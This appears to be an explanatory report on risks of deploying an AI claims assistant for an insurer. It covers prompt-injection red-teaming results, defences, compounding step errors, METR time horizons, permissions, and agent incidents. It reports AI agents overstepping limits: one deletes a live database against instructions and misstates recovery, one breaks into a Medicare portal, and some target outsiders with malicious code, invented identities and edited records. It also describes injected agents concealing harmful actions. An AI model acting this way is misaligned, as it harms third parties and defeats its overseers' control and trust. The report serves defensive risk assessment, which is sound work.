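In January 2025 CAISI published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes a test of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich in which an agent has tools for tasks such as email, travel and banking. In each scenario the agent had a legitimate task and came across data containing an attack. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

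The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and specialists from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks using some of the office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three simulated workplaces. The model is now obsolete, but the jump shows why a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who studies it.

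CAISI also measured persistence. Across five harmful tasks the average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which for these figures is practically 100%. The measured rate was lower because some tasks were much harder to induce than others. An insurer should therefore look for the rate on the action it fears most, since an average can hide it in either direction.

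Gray Swan, a security company, then ran a much larger test, a public contest supported by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by writing hostile text for an email, file or web page that an agent would read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final response to the user. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant sorting mail mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

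The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's account of the results, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, confirms that participants hijacked every model at least once. They hijacked even Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest. Agents that called tools, as the claims assistant does, were more vulnerable (4.8%) than those that operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

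These rates do not estimate how often real attacks succeed, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger writing to an insurer would have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. That bound may be too low, because the rates average over participants of very different skill, and a few experts had a disproportionate influence on the results. The organisers also simulated many of the tools and switched off extended reasoning for most of the models.

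After the contest, the researchers tried a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A single discovery could therefore expose many products at once, including products from unrelated companies.

### Results from 2026

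Newer models do considerably better, though the results depend heavily on the setting. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic's system cards. VentureBeat covered the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered the Opus 5 card from later that year.

| Model | Setting and defences | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
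|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding agent | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

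In a separate test of browser agents in Anthropic's own software, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. Anthropic released the 5.2 versions in November.

The Opus 4.6 figures are the most useful to an integrator because they show that a model has no single rate of resistance that an insurer could copy into its hazard log. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack as a coding agent, but most persistent attacks succeeded when it operated a screen. The attacks also differed between the two settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaffolding. The claims assistant matches none of the tested settings, so the insurer would have to test that assistant itself.

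The browser result is impressive but narrow. Even if the 129 scenarios had been a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. They were not a random sample, and an attacker can search for a scenario nobody tried. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% came from that kind of search, although against a much weaker model. The browser result also applies only to Anthropic's software, and another company's scaffolding may lack the same protections.

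Progress between versions is clearer because Gray Swan's general test allowed the same number of attempts against Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Comparisons with older results are less reliable. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100 on a late-2025 Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Rates for rival models were as high as 92%. That benchmark may have contained harder attacks than the 2026 one.

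Comparing providers is even harder. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's February disclosures with those of two other developers and found that neither of the other two published success rates over repeated attempts, or results with and without safeguards. An insurer choosing a model on this criterion would have little evidence besides contests like Gray Swan's.

### What the defences achieve

Training can teach a model to give the operator's instructions priority over instructions in data. This helps every product that uses the model, with no work by the integrator. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, though the two models scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. When they reran the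 selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that improvement may be because nobody had designed attacks for the newer model.

The integrator can also mark which parts of the input are data. David C considers this worthwhile because it makes attacks harder, but it still depends on the model treating the marked text as data.

Input filters examine text before the model reads it and block what looks like an attack. They are easy to add to an existing product and catch crude attempts. However, attackers can get past a filter that looks for known phrases by rewording them, and EchoLeak got past a trained classifier. Willison is suspicious of products that advertise a 95% detection rate, which would be a failing grade in web security. In the Opus 4.6 test, added safeguards reduced the attack success rate over 200 attempts by about a quarter, which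 would not justify giving the claims assistant access to every customer's file.

Limits on permissions work differently, because ordinary software enforces them whatever the model outputs. They reduce what an injection can do after it fools the model, but they don't make it less likely to succeed in fooling it. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that while a model processes information from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger cannot open the insurer's customer files, so a model should not be able to open them while reading a stranger's mail.

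The insurer could apply this by splitting the work. In one call, the model reads the mail without access to any tools and fills in a form with a policy number, a date and an amount. Ordinary software then checks the form, confirms that the sender is the policyholder, and opens only the file for that policy. An attacker can still get a false amount into the form, as a dishonest customer always could, but cannot make the assistant search other people's files. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs like this, which keep untrusted text away from decisions about what the system does next.

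Using a form makes the system less flexible. The form has no box for a customer in hospital who wants the letter sent to her daughter, so a member of staff would have to deal with that request. Microsoft's customers face a similar choice with Copilot. They can set it to ignore external emails, which blocks the route EchoLeak used but also leaves out information employees may need.

Monitoring can catch some of the remaining attacks. Attackers usually need several tries, so David C advises logging failed tool calls as a possible early sign of an attack. Reading the assistant's replies is much less reliable, since the contest showed that agents can take a harmful action and then give a normal-looking answer. The full record of tool calls would reveal the action, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

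### Whether a complete fix is possible

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, says prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, because the model does not inherently distinguish between instructions and data. OpenAI said much the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder. Gruss, of Aim Security, is more hopeful about redesigning either models, to separate instructions from data better, or the software around them, to impose mandatory limits.

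The results for Opus 5 make the pessimistic view harder to defend than it was in 2025. If success rates keep falling, an attack may eventually cost a criminal more than the £200 he hopes to gain. But the argument from the model's design is about guarantees, and a low measured rate doesn't provide one. The lack of a guarantee matters more as the number of attempts and the size of the possible loss increase. A rate that might be acceptable for an assistant that can send out one customer's details would be reckless for one that can send out a million customers' details.

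David C therefore advises organisations to treat injection as a risk that remains after every control, and not to use a language model where the system cannot tolerate that risk. A better model would justify lowering the likelihood recorded in the insurer's hazard log, but not closing the entry while the assistant can still read mail from strangers, open every file and send replies.

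## Errors that accumulate over many steps

The claims assistant can also get a claim wrong when nobody is attacking it. A complicated claim may take dozens of steps, such as finding the policy, comparing dates, asking for a missing receipt and working out the amount. A mistake at any step can end up in the payment, and even a model that rarely makes mistakes may make one somewhere in a long claim. The rate of wrong payments depends on the number of steps and the checks between them as well as on the model, so the insurer can have a serious hazard even if the model is as accurate as its provider promised.

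### The compounding formula

Suppose that a claim takes *n* steps, that each step succeeds with the same probability *p* whatever happened at the others, and that a single error spoils the claim. The chance that two steps both succeed is *p* × *p*, and the chance that all of them do is

*p*ⁿ

Over 100 steps, a model with *p* = 0.99 gets about 37% of claims right, and a model with *p* = 0.999 gets about 90% right. In a test of single steps, the two models would differ by 0.9 percentage points.

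Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the longest task *H* that a model can complete with a chosen success rate *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.99 has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at *p* = 0.999 it has an even chance of completing 693. An insurer that wants 99% of claims processed correctly can allow at most one step per claim at the lower accuracy and ten at the higher.

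Checks improve these figures. If a person or a piece of software examines each step, and catches and repairs a fraction *c* of the errors, the chance of success becomes

[1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]ⁿ

With *p* = 0.99 and checks that repair 80% of errors, about 82% of 100-step claims are correct, the same as with a model that makes a fifth as many errors. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that every repair is correct and that no check rejects a good step.

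A single check at step 100 cannot recover money the assistant may have sent at step 40, even though checking only at the end gives an even better calculated result. If that check finds and repairs 80% of the spoiled claims, 87% of all claims end up correct.

### Where the assumptions fail

Errors cluster in the harder claims. Suppose the assistant makes no errors on the simpler half of the insurer's claims and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. The average is still 99%, but about 57% of 100-step claims come out right, rather than the 37% the formula gives. Whenever difficulty varies between claims like this, applying the formula to the average step underestimates the share of claims that come out right.

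Some errors do no harm. The assistant might run a pointless search or misspell a greeting, and the customer still gets the right amount. A harmless error affects the success rate the same way a repaired one does, so if four errors in five were harmless, the rate would again be 82%.

Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes. If an agent mistypes a policy number and no such policy exists, the search returns an error message and the agent can try again. But if the mistyped number belongs to another customer, the search returns that customer's file, and nothing prompts a second attempt. An agent's ability to repair its mistakes therefore depends partly on what its tools report, which the model provider does not decide.

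Other departures from the formula make matters worse. If the assistant opens the wrong customer's file at step two, it may carry out the next 98 steps flawlessly for the wrong person. Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as the share of steps that correctly update the model's previous state, even if that state was already wrong. On that measure, the assistant would score 99 out of 100 despite processing the claim for the wrong customer. An early error can also make the model more likely to make new ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues tested directly.

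### A long task with the plan supplied

Their experiment separates carrying out a plan from making one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn.

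The models still failed quickly when they had to answer without reasoning first. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If accuracy were constant, it would have to be about 95% per turn to produce that result, which is well short of near-perfect. But per-turn accuracy fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, choosing what share were wrong. Even when the whole history was correct, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests they struggle with long inputs. Very large models mostly avoided that problem, but all of these models did worse as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

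Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 did not fall even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. At a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432, while large models that answered directly failed beyond about six.

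These models are now old, and adding numbers is very different from handling claims. The task also gives no credit when the model later corrects a mistake. The experiment is still good evidence that per-step accuracy can change during a task, and it shows that the integrator can influence that accuracy. Switching off extended reasoning to save money may bring self-conditioning back. Removing old answers from the model's input can reduce it, though a claims assistant may need some of those answers later.

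### Several agents on one task

Allianz's system for spoiled-food claims divides each claim among seven agents. This makes each agent's job simpler, but one agent's output becomes another's input, so an error can pass between them.

According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 kinds under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. Experts developed the categories by reading records, and a language model then applied them on a larger scale, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026). The collection shows what kinds of failure occur, but an insurer can't learn from it how often its own agents will fail.

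An early version of the study covered five frameworks and 150 tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the researchers tried defining the agents' roles more clearly and changing how they coordinated, but found these measures insufficient. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better models alone would not remove all the failures. This is plausible for handoffs, because even a good model cannot use a fact that another agent never passed on, but less convincing for verification failures, because a better model might check better.

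The arrangement of the agents affects which errors survive. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three forecasts that went wrong. In a pipeline, where each agent hands its work to the next, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In a group whose members criticised one another's answers, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. A group that aimed for consensus settled near the midpoint. The paper gives only one case of each, so it illustrates the mechanisms but doesn't establish how common they are.

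*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes using redundancy and consensus to reduce these errors. If three agents perform each step, each with an independent error rate of 1%, and a majority vote decides the result, the error rate falls to about 0.03% and 97% of 100-step claims are processed correctly. These figures slightly understate the benefit because they count any two wrong answers as a wrong majority, even if the answers differ. But if all three agents make half of their errors together, voting cannot correct those shared errors, and only about 60% of claims are processed correctly. Copies of the same model reading the same smudged receipt are likely to share mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only marginally increased the length of the tasks their models could complete.

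A check that works differently from the model is more useful. Ordinary software can compare the policy number with the sender's name, or the payment with the total on the receipt, and it will probably not fail on the same claims as the model. It can also stop a wrong result from passing to the next agent, which a vote at the end of the pipeline cannot do.

### Half-lives and time horizons

Real tasks seldom divide into countable steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

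Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results follow a version of the compounding formula, with minutes of human work in place of steps. In this reading, an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far, stays the same. "Hazard rate" is a statistical term unrelated to the hazards in a hazard log. With a constant rate, the 50% horizon is a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

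The idea predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, that gives 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data, and took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data:

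*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/λ)ᵏ]

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, λ sets the scale, and *k* determines whether the failure rate falls (*k* below 1), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises (*k* above 1) as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

The value of *k* makes an enormous difference at high reliability. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The two curves give these lengths for higher success rates:

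| Success rate required | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 7 seconds |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 was 25 minutes, which supports the falling rate. Nobody has measured the figures in the bottom row. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

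An insurer could rely on the assistant only if its success rate were well above 50%. The best-known measure of AI progress gives almost no direct evidence about performance in that range, but it indicates that the length of task the assistant can complete dependably is a small fraction of the headline length.

### Whether failures become less likely as a task goes on

An agent's failure rate can fall over time when measured across many tasks, even if the agent does not become less likely to fail as it works through any one of them. Hard tasks might produce most of the early failures, so that the tasks remaining are mostly easy. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves METR usually fits are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

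Repeated attempts can help distinguish these cases. Suppose two agents each succeed on 50% of single attempts. An agent that always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the rest will succeed both times on 50% of tasks if it tries each one twice, while an agent with an even chance at every task will do so on only 25%. METR's results for GPT-5 fall between these two patterns. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

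Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's records of individual runs and found no evidence that the failure rate falls over the course of a task. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the rate appears to rise. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, which cannot be confirmed from the data, and a rising rate might only mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and then climbs, so an extra minute of human time does not always mean the same increase in difficulty.

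An insurer that only wants to know how many claims will fail needs only the curve across a realistic mix of claims. To decide where to put checks, it needs to know the pattern of errors within a claim. If errors become more likely late in a claim, the insurer should not relax its checks just because the assistant has done well so far.

### What current agents achieve

METR's existing tasks can't reliably measure the newest models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an already wide 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The estimates also depend on how long the tasks take humans, which is itself uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates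 that a plausible systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though it would hardly affect how fast they are doubling.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

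Figures from everyday work are lower than those from benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) contrasts that 79% with a 75% failure rate on complex code for running models, so an average across all research tasks would be a poor guide to performance on either kind of work.

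Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's data with estimated METR horizons for models of similar ability. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents could handle. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam extrapolated from a general index of ability rather than using METR measurements, and because OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over. Its direction agrees with the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), where six models tried real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and none met the group's standard for an employee.

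One reason for such gaps, according to METR, is that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs depend on context and on other people. A claim for spoiled food is simpler than most research, but the customer may leave things out, and no automatic test can check whether the assistant has understood the letter.

### From a step score to a failure rate for claims

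Suppose the model provider has tested its model thoroughly and truthfully states that it gets 99% of single steps right. Under the simple formula, that score is compatible with all of these results:

| Workflow the insurer might build | Claims that come out right |
|---|---|
| 10 steps, no checks | 90% |
| 10 steps, checks repair 80% of errors | 98% |
| 100 steps, no checks | 37% |
| 100 steps, checks repair 80% of errors | 82% |

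With the same model, a workflow's failure rate ranges from 2% to 63%, depending on its length and checks. The integrator and the deployer choose both after the provider has finished testing, and they can change them without telling the provider. A model that meets its stated 99% success rate per step can therefore be part of a workflow that fails most of the time.

The percentages also give every failure equal weight, whether a claim ends with a badly worded letter or with £200 in a stranger's account, although only the letter is easy to correct. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend matching the check to the action's risk, so that the system may carry out low-risk actions automatically, a person confirms medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and high-risk ones need independent verification. For the claims assistant, this means letting searches run freely and putting the strictest check immediately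 before the payment. Whether the assistant should have authority to pay at all is a separate question.

The check should compare the payment with the original documents. If it uses only the amount the assistant worked out earlier, it will miss a misread receipt. The hazard log should record that an amount can go from the first reading of a receipt to payment without anyone comparing it with the receipt again. An engineer can look for this gap in the design without knowing the model's error rate.

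To estimate how often claims fail, somebody has to run whole claims through the finished system and compare the results with the right answers. If 300 representative claims all come out right, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. Running some claims several times would show whether the assistant fails at random or always on the same kind of claim, which staff could then handle themselves. The estimate holds only for the workflow as tested, so the insurer would need a new one after adding steps, removing a check or changing the model.

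## Authority to act, and agents that affect one another

Before deciding where to put checks on payments, the insurer has to decide what the claims assistant may do and how long it may act unwatched. A system's authority is what its credentials allow it to do. Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. A system's autonomy is how long it acts without a person stepping in.

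An assistant that sorts mail all weekend has a lot of autonomy and very little authority. One that can pay out £20,000 but waits for a clerk before every step has the opposite. The money at stake depends on both. If the assistant can pay at most *a* pounds at a time and makes up to *r* payments an hour, and a person reviews its work every *t* hours, the most the insurer can lose before anyone notices is

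*a* × *r* × *t*

With a £200 limit per payment, 30 payments an hour and one review at the end of an eight-hour day, the exposure between reviews is £48,000. Hourly reviews would reduce it to £6,000, and a £50 limit with daily reviews to £12,000. The integrator usually sets the limit and the claims manager sets the reviews, so either can change the exposure without the other knowing.

Autonomy is hard to specify in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats it as a result of the model's behaviour, the product's design and how people supervise it. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so changes in how people used the product probably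 explain part of it.

Authority is easier to inspect because most of it sits in configuration files. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends listing an AI system's roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong. A delegation token is a credential that lets one party act on another's behalf.

### Permissions that combine

Permissions that look harmless individually can be risky in combination. Suppose the assistant may pay up to £200 on a claim without asking anyone. To save staff some typing, the claims department later lets it open a new claim whenever a customer's letter mentions a separate loss. Opening a claim pays out nothing, and the payment limit keeps each mistake small. But with both permissions, the assistant can split a £600 loss into three claims and pay them all without a person seeing any of them. The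 total it can pay without approval is now £200 times the number of claims it opens.

This can happen even when the customer is honest, since a letter about a power cut may well describe the freezer, the fridge and the carpet separately. A model might also split a payment to get round a limit, as one did with a $2,000 bank transfer in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

Reviewing permissions one at a time will not find harms that arise from combining them. Twelve permissions form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and the order of use can matter too. It is quicker to start from the harm, such as a large payment that nobody has approved, and ask which sequences of permitted actions could produce it. The remedy here is a monthly limit on the total paid to each customer, which the payment software enforces regardless of the number of claims.

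### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is any program that uses legitimate authority for the wrong party or the wrong purpose, including an assistant hijacked by hostile mail. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the original case. A compiler, which turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write usage statistics to a protected folder. Users could also tell it where to save its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file in the protected folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

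The claims assistant can become a confused deputy without an attacker. Suppose the insurer allows trainees to read claims but not to approve payments. A trainee asks the assistant to finish a claim, and it pays the customer. The payment service checks the assistant's credential, which is valid, but cannot identify who asked for the payment. Trainees can therefore use the assistant to make payments that the insurer's other systems would block.

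A better design sends limited authority with each request. When a customer opens a claim, ordinary software could issue a token that authorises up to £200 to one payee under one policy and expires after a week. The payment service would reject anything outside those terms, whatever the model's output. If a trainee made the request, the software would issue no payment token. This design depends on the tool supplier. If a payment company offers its customers only a single key with full access, the integrator has to build the limits separately.

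### What approval prompts achieve

Many products instead ask a person to confirm each action. Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many harmless requests that they stop reading them.

Suppose the assistant proposes 400 payments a day and one in a thousand is wrong. Over 250 working days, the clerk who approves them will see about 100 wrong payments among 100,000. If the clerk reads carefully and catches 90% of the errors, 10 get through. If months of routine approvals reduce the catch rate to 30%, 70 get through, and the hazard log still lists staff approval as a control.

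Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. It therefore argues against rules that would require approval of every action.

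Users' habits clearly changed, but the effect on safety is uncertain. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither figure measures how often someone stopped a harmful action. The study also did not measure whether people who still approved by hand read what they approved, so it is only indirect evidence of approval fatigue. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers accept fewer prompts, though its argument is reasonable for code, which people can test before they release it.

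In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and one example was an email to a customer. The claims assistant, however, sends such an email at the end of every claim, often with a payment. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, but these figures are upper limits because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

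An insurer can keep approval useful by asking for it less often. If only payments to new accounts need a person's approval, and these make up 2% of the total, the clerk sees eight a day and has time to call the customer. Software then has to catch wrong amounts going to familiar accounts.

### Three incidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to alter nothing without permission. The agent also wrongly stated that the data could not be recovered. Replit had combined the agent, hosting and database in one product, and the agent had permission to change live data. The freeze existed only as text in the model's input. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced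 that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

In the next case, nobody had deliberately connected the damaged system to the agent. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. A flaw in the portal let anyone run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account.

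OpenAI had trained the model and was running the agent itself, without the usual safeguards of its public products. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had not agreed to any of this and did not know that its server had become part of an AI system's environment. OpenAI recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it the next day.

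The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assembled the system in the remaining case. The institute tests models on simulated networks, where an agent has to complete a task such as finding protected data. In July 2026 it carried out 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the simulation. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

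AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the model providers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the task description made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring alerted staff, who stopped all the runs within an hour.

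### Failures of judgement and failures of permission

A model shows poor judgement when it requests an action that a sensible person with the same instructions and access would not take. Permissions are too broad when they allow actions the task does not need. Both problems can occur in the same incident, and correcting either may be enough to prevent the harm.

AISI's test allows a rough comparison between models, because they had similar access. All 19 actions came from two models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of the 43 runs it took part in, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. This difference suggests that permissions alone do not explain the behaviour. But most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the nine runs were not nine separate decisions, and some of the other models may have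 lacked the skill.

The agents' actions are stronger evidence of poor judgement. In some runs an agent targeted outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent that had submitted it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Stricter permissions could still have prevented most of the incident. The agents needed the internet only to download tools, so AISI could have blocked posting and messaging.

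The other two incidents are harder to divide.

| Incident | Change in permissions that might have prevented it | Evidence about the model's judgement | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No access to live data during the freeze | The agent acted against a clear instruction | Everything in the model's input when it issued the command |
| Medicare portal | A list of approved sites, if it left out the portal | The agent tried a second source of non-public data after failing at the first | The agent's full instructions and network limits |

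A list of approved sites might well have included the Medicare portal, which exists to publish statistics like those the agent was collecting. The agent's technical authority therefore extended to anything the portal failed to block, which no list of credentials would have shown. This suggests judgement mattered more here than at Replit, but a fair comparison would require the agent's instructions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the Australian government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident but did not publish the findings.

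Other incidents have the same problem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents misbehaved, warns that public accounts often give too little information to interpret what happened. Of the 24 cases it took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, so it also provides little evidence about what happens at ordinary deployers.

Fuller records would help, but they would not always be enough to identify which agent caused a failure. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of failed tasks involving several agents. The best AI system identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of cases.

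### The October 2026 guidance

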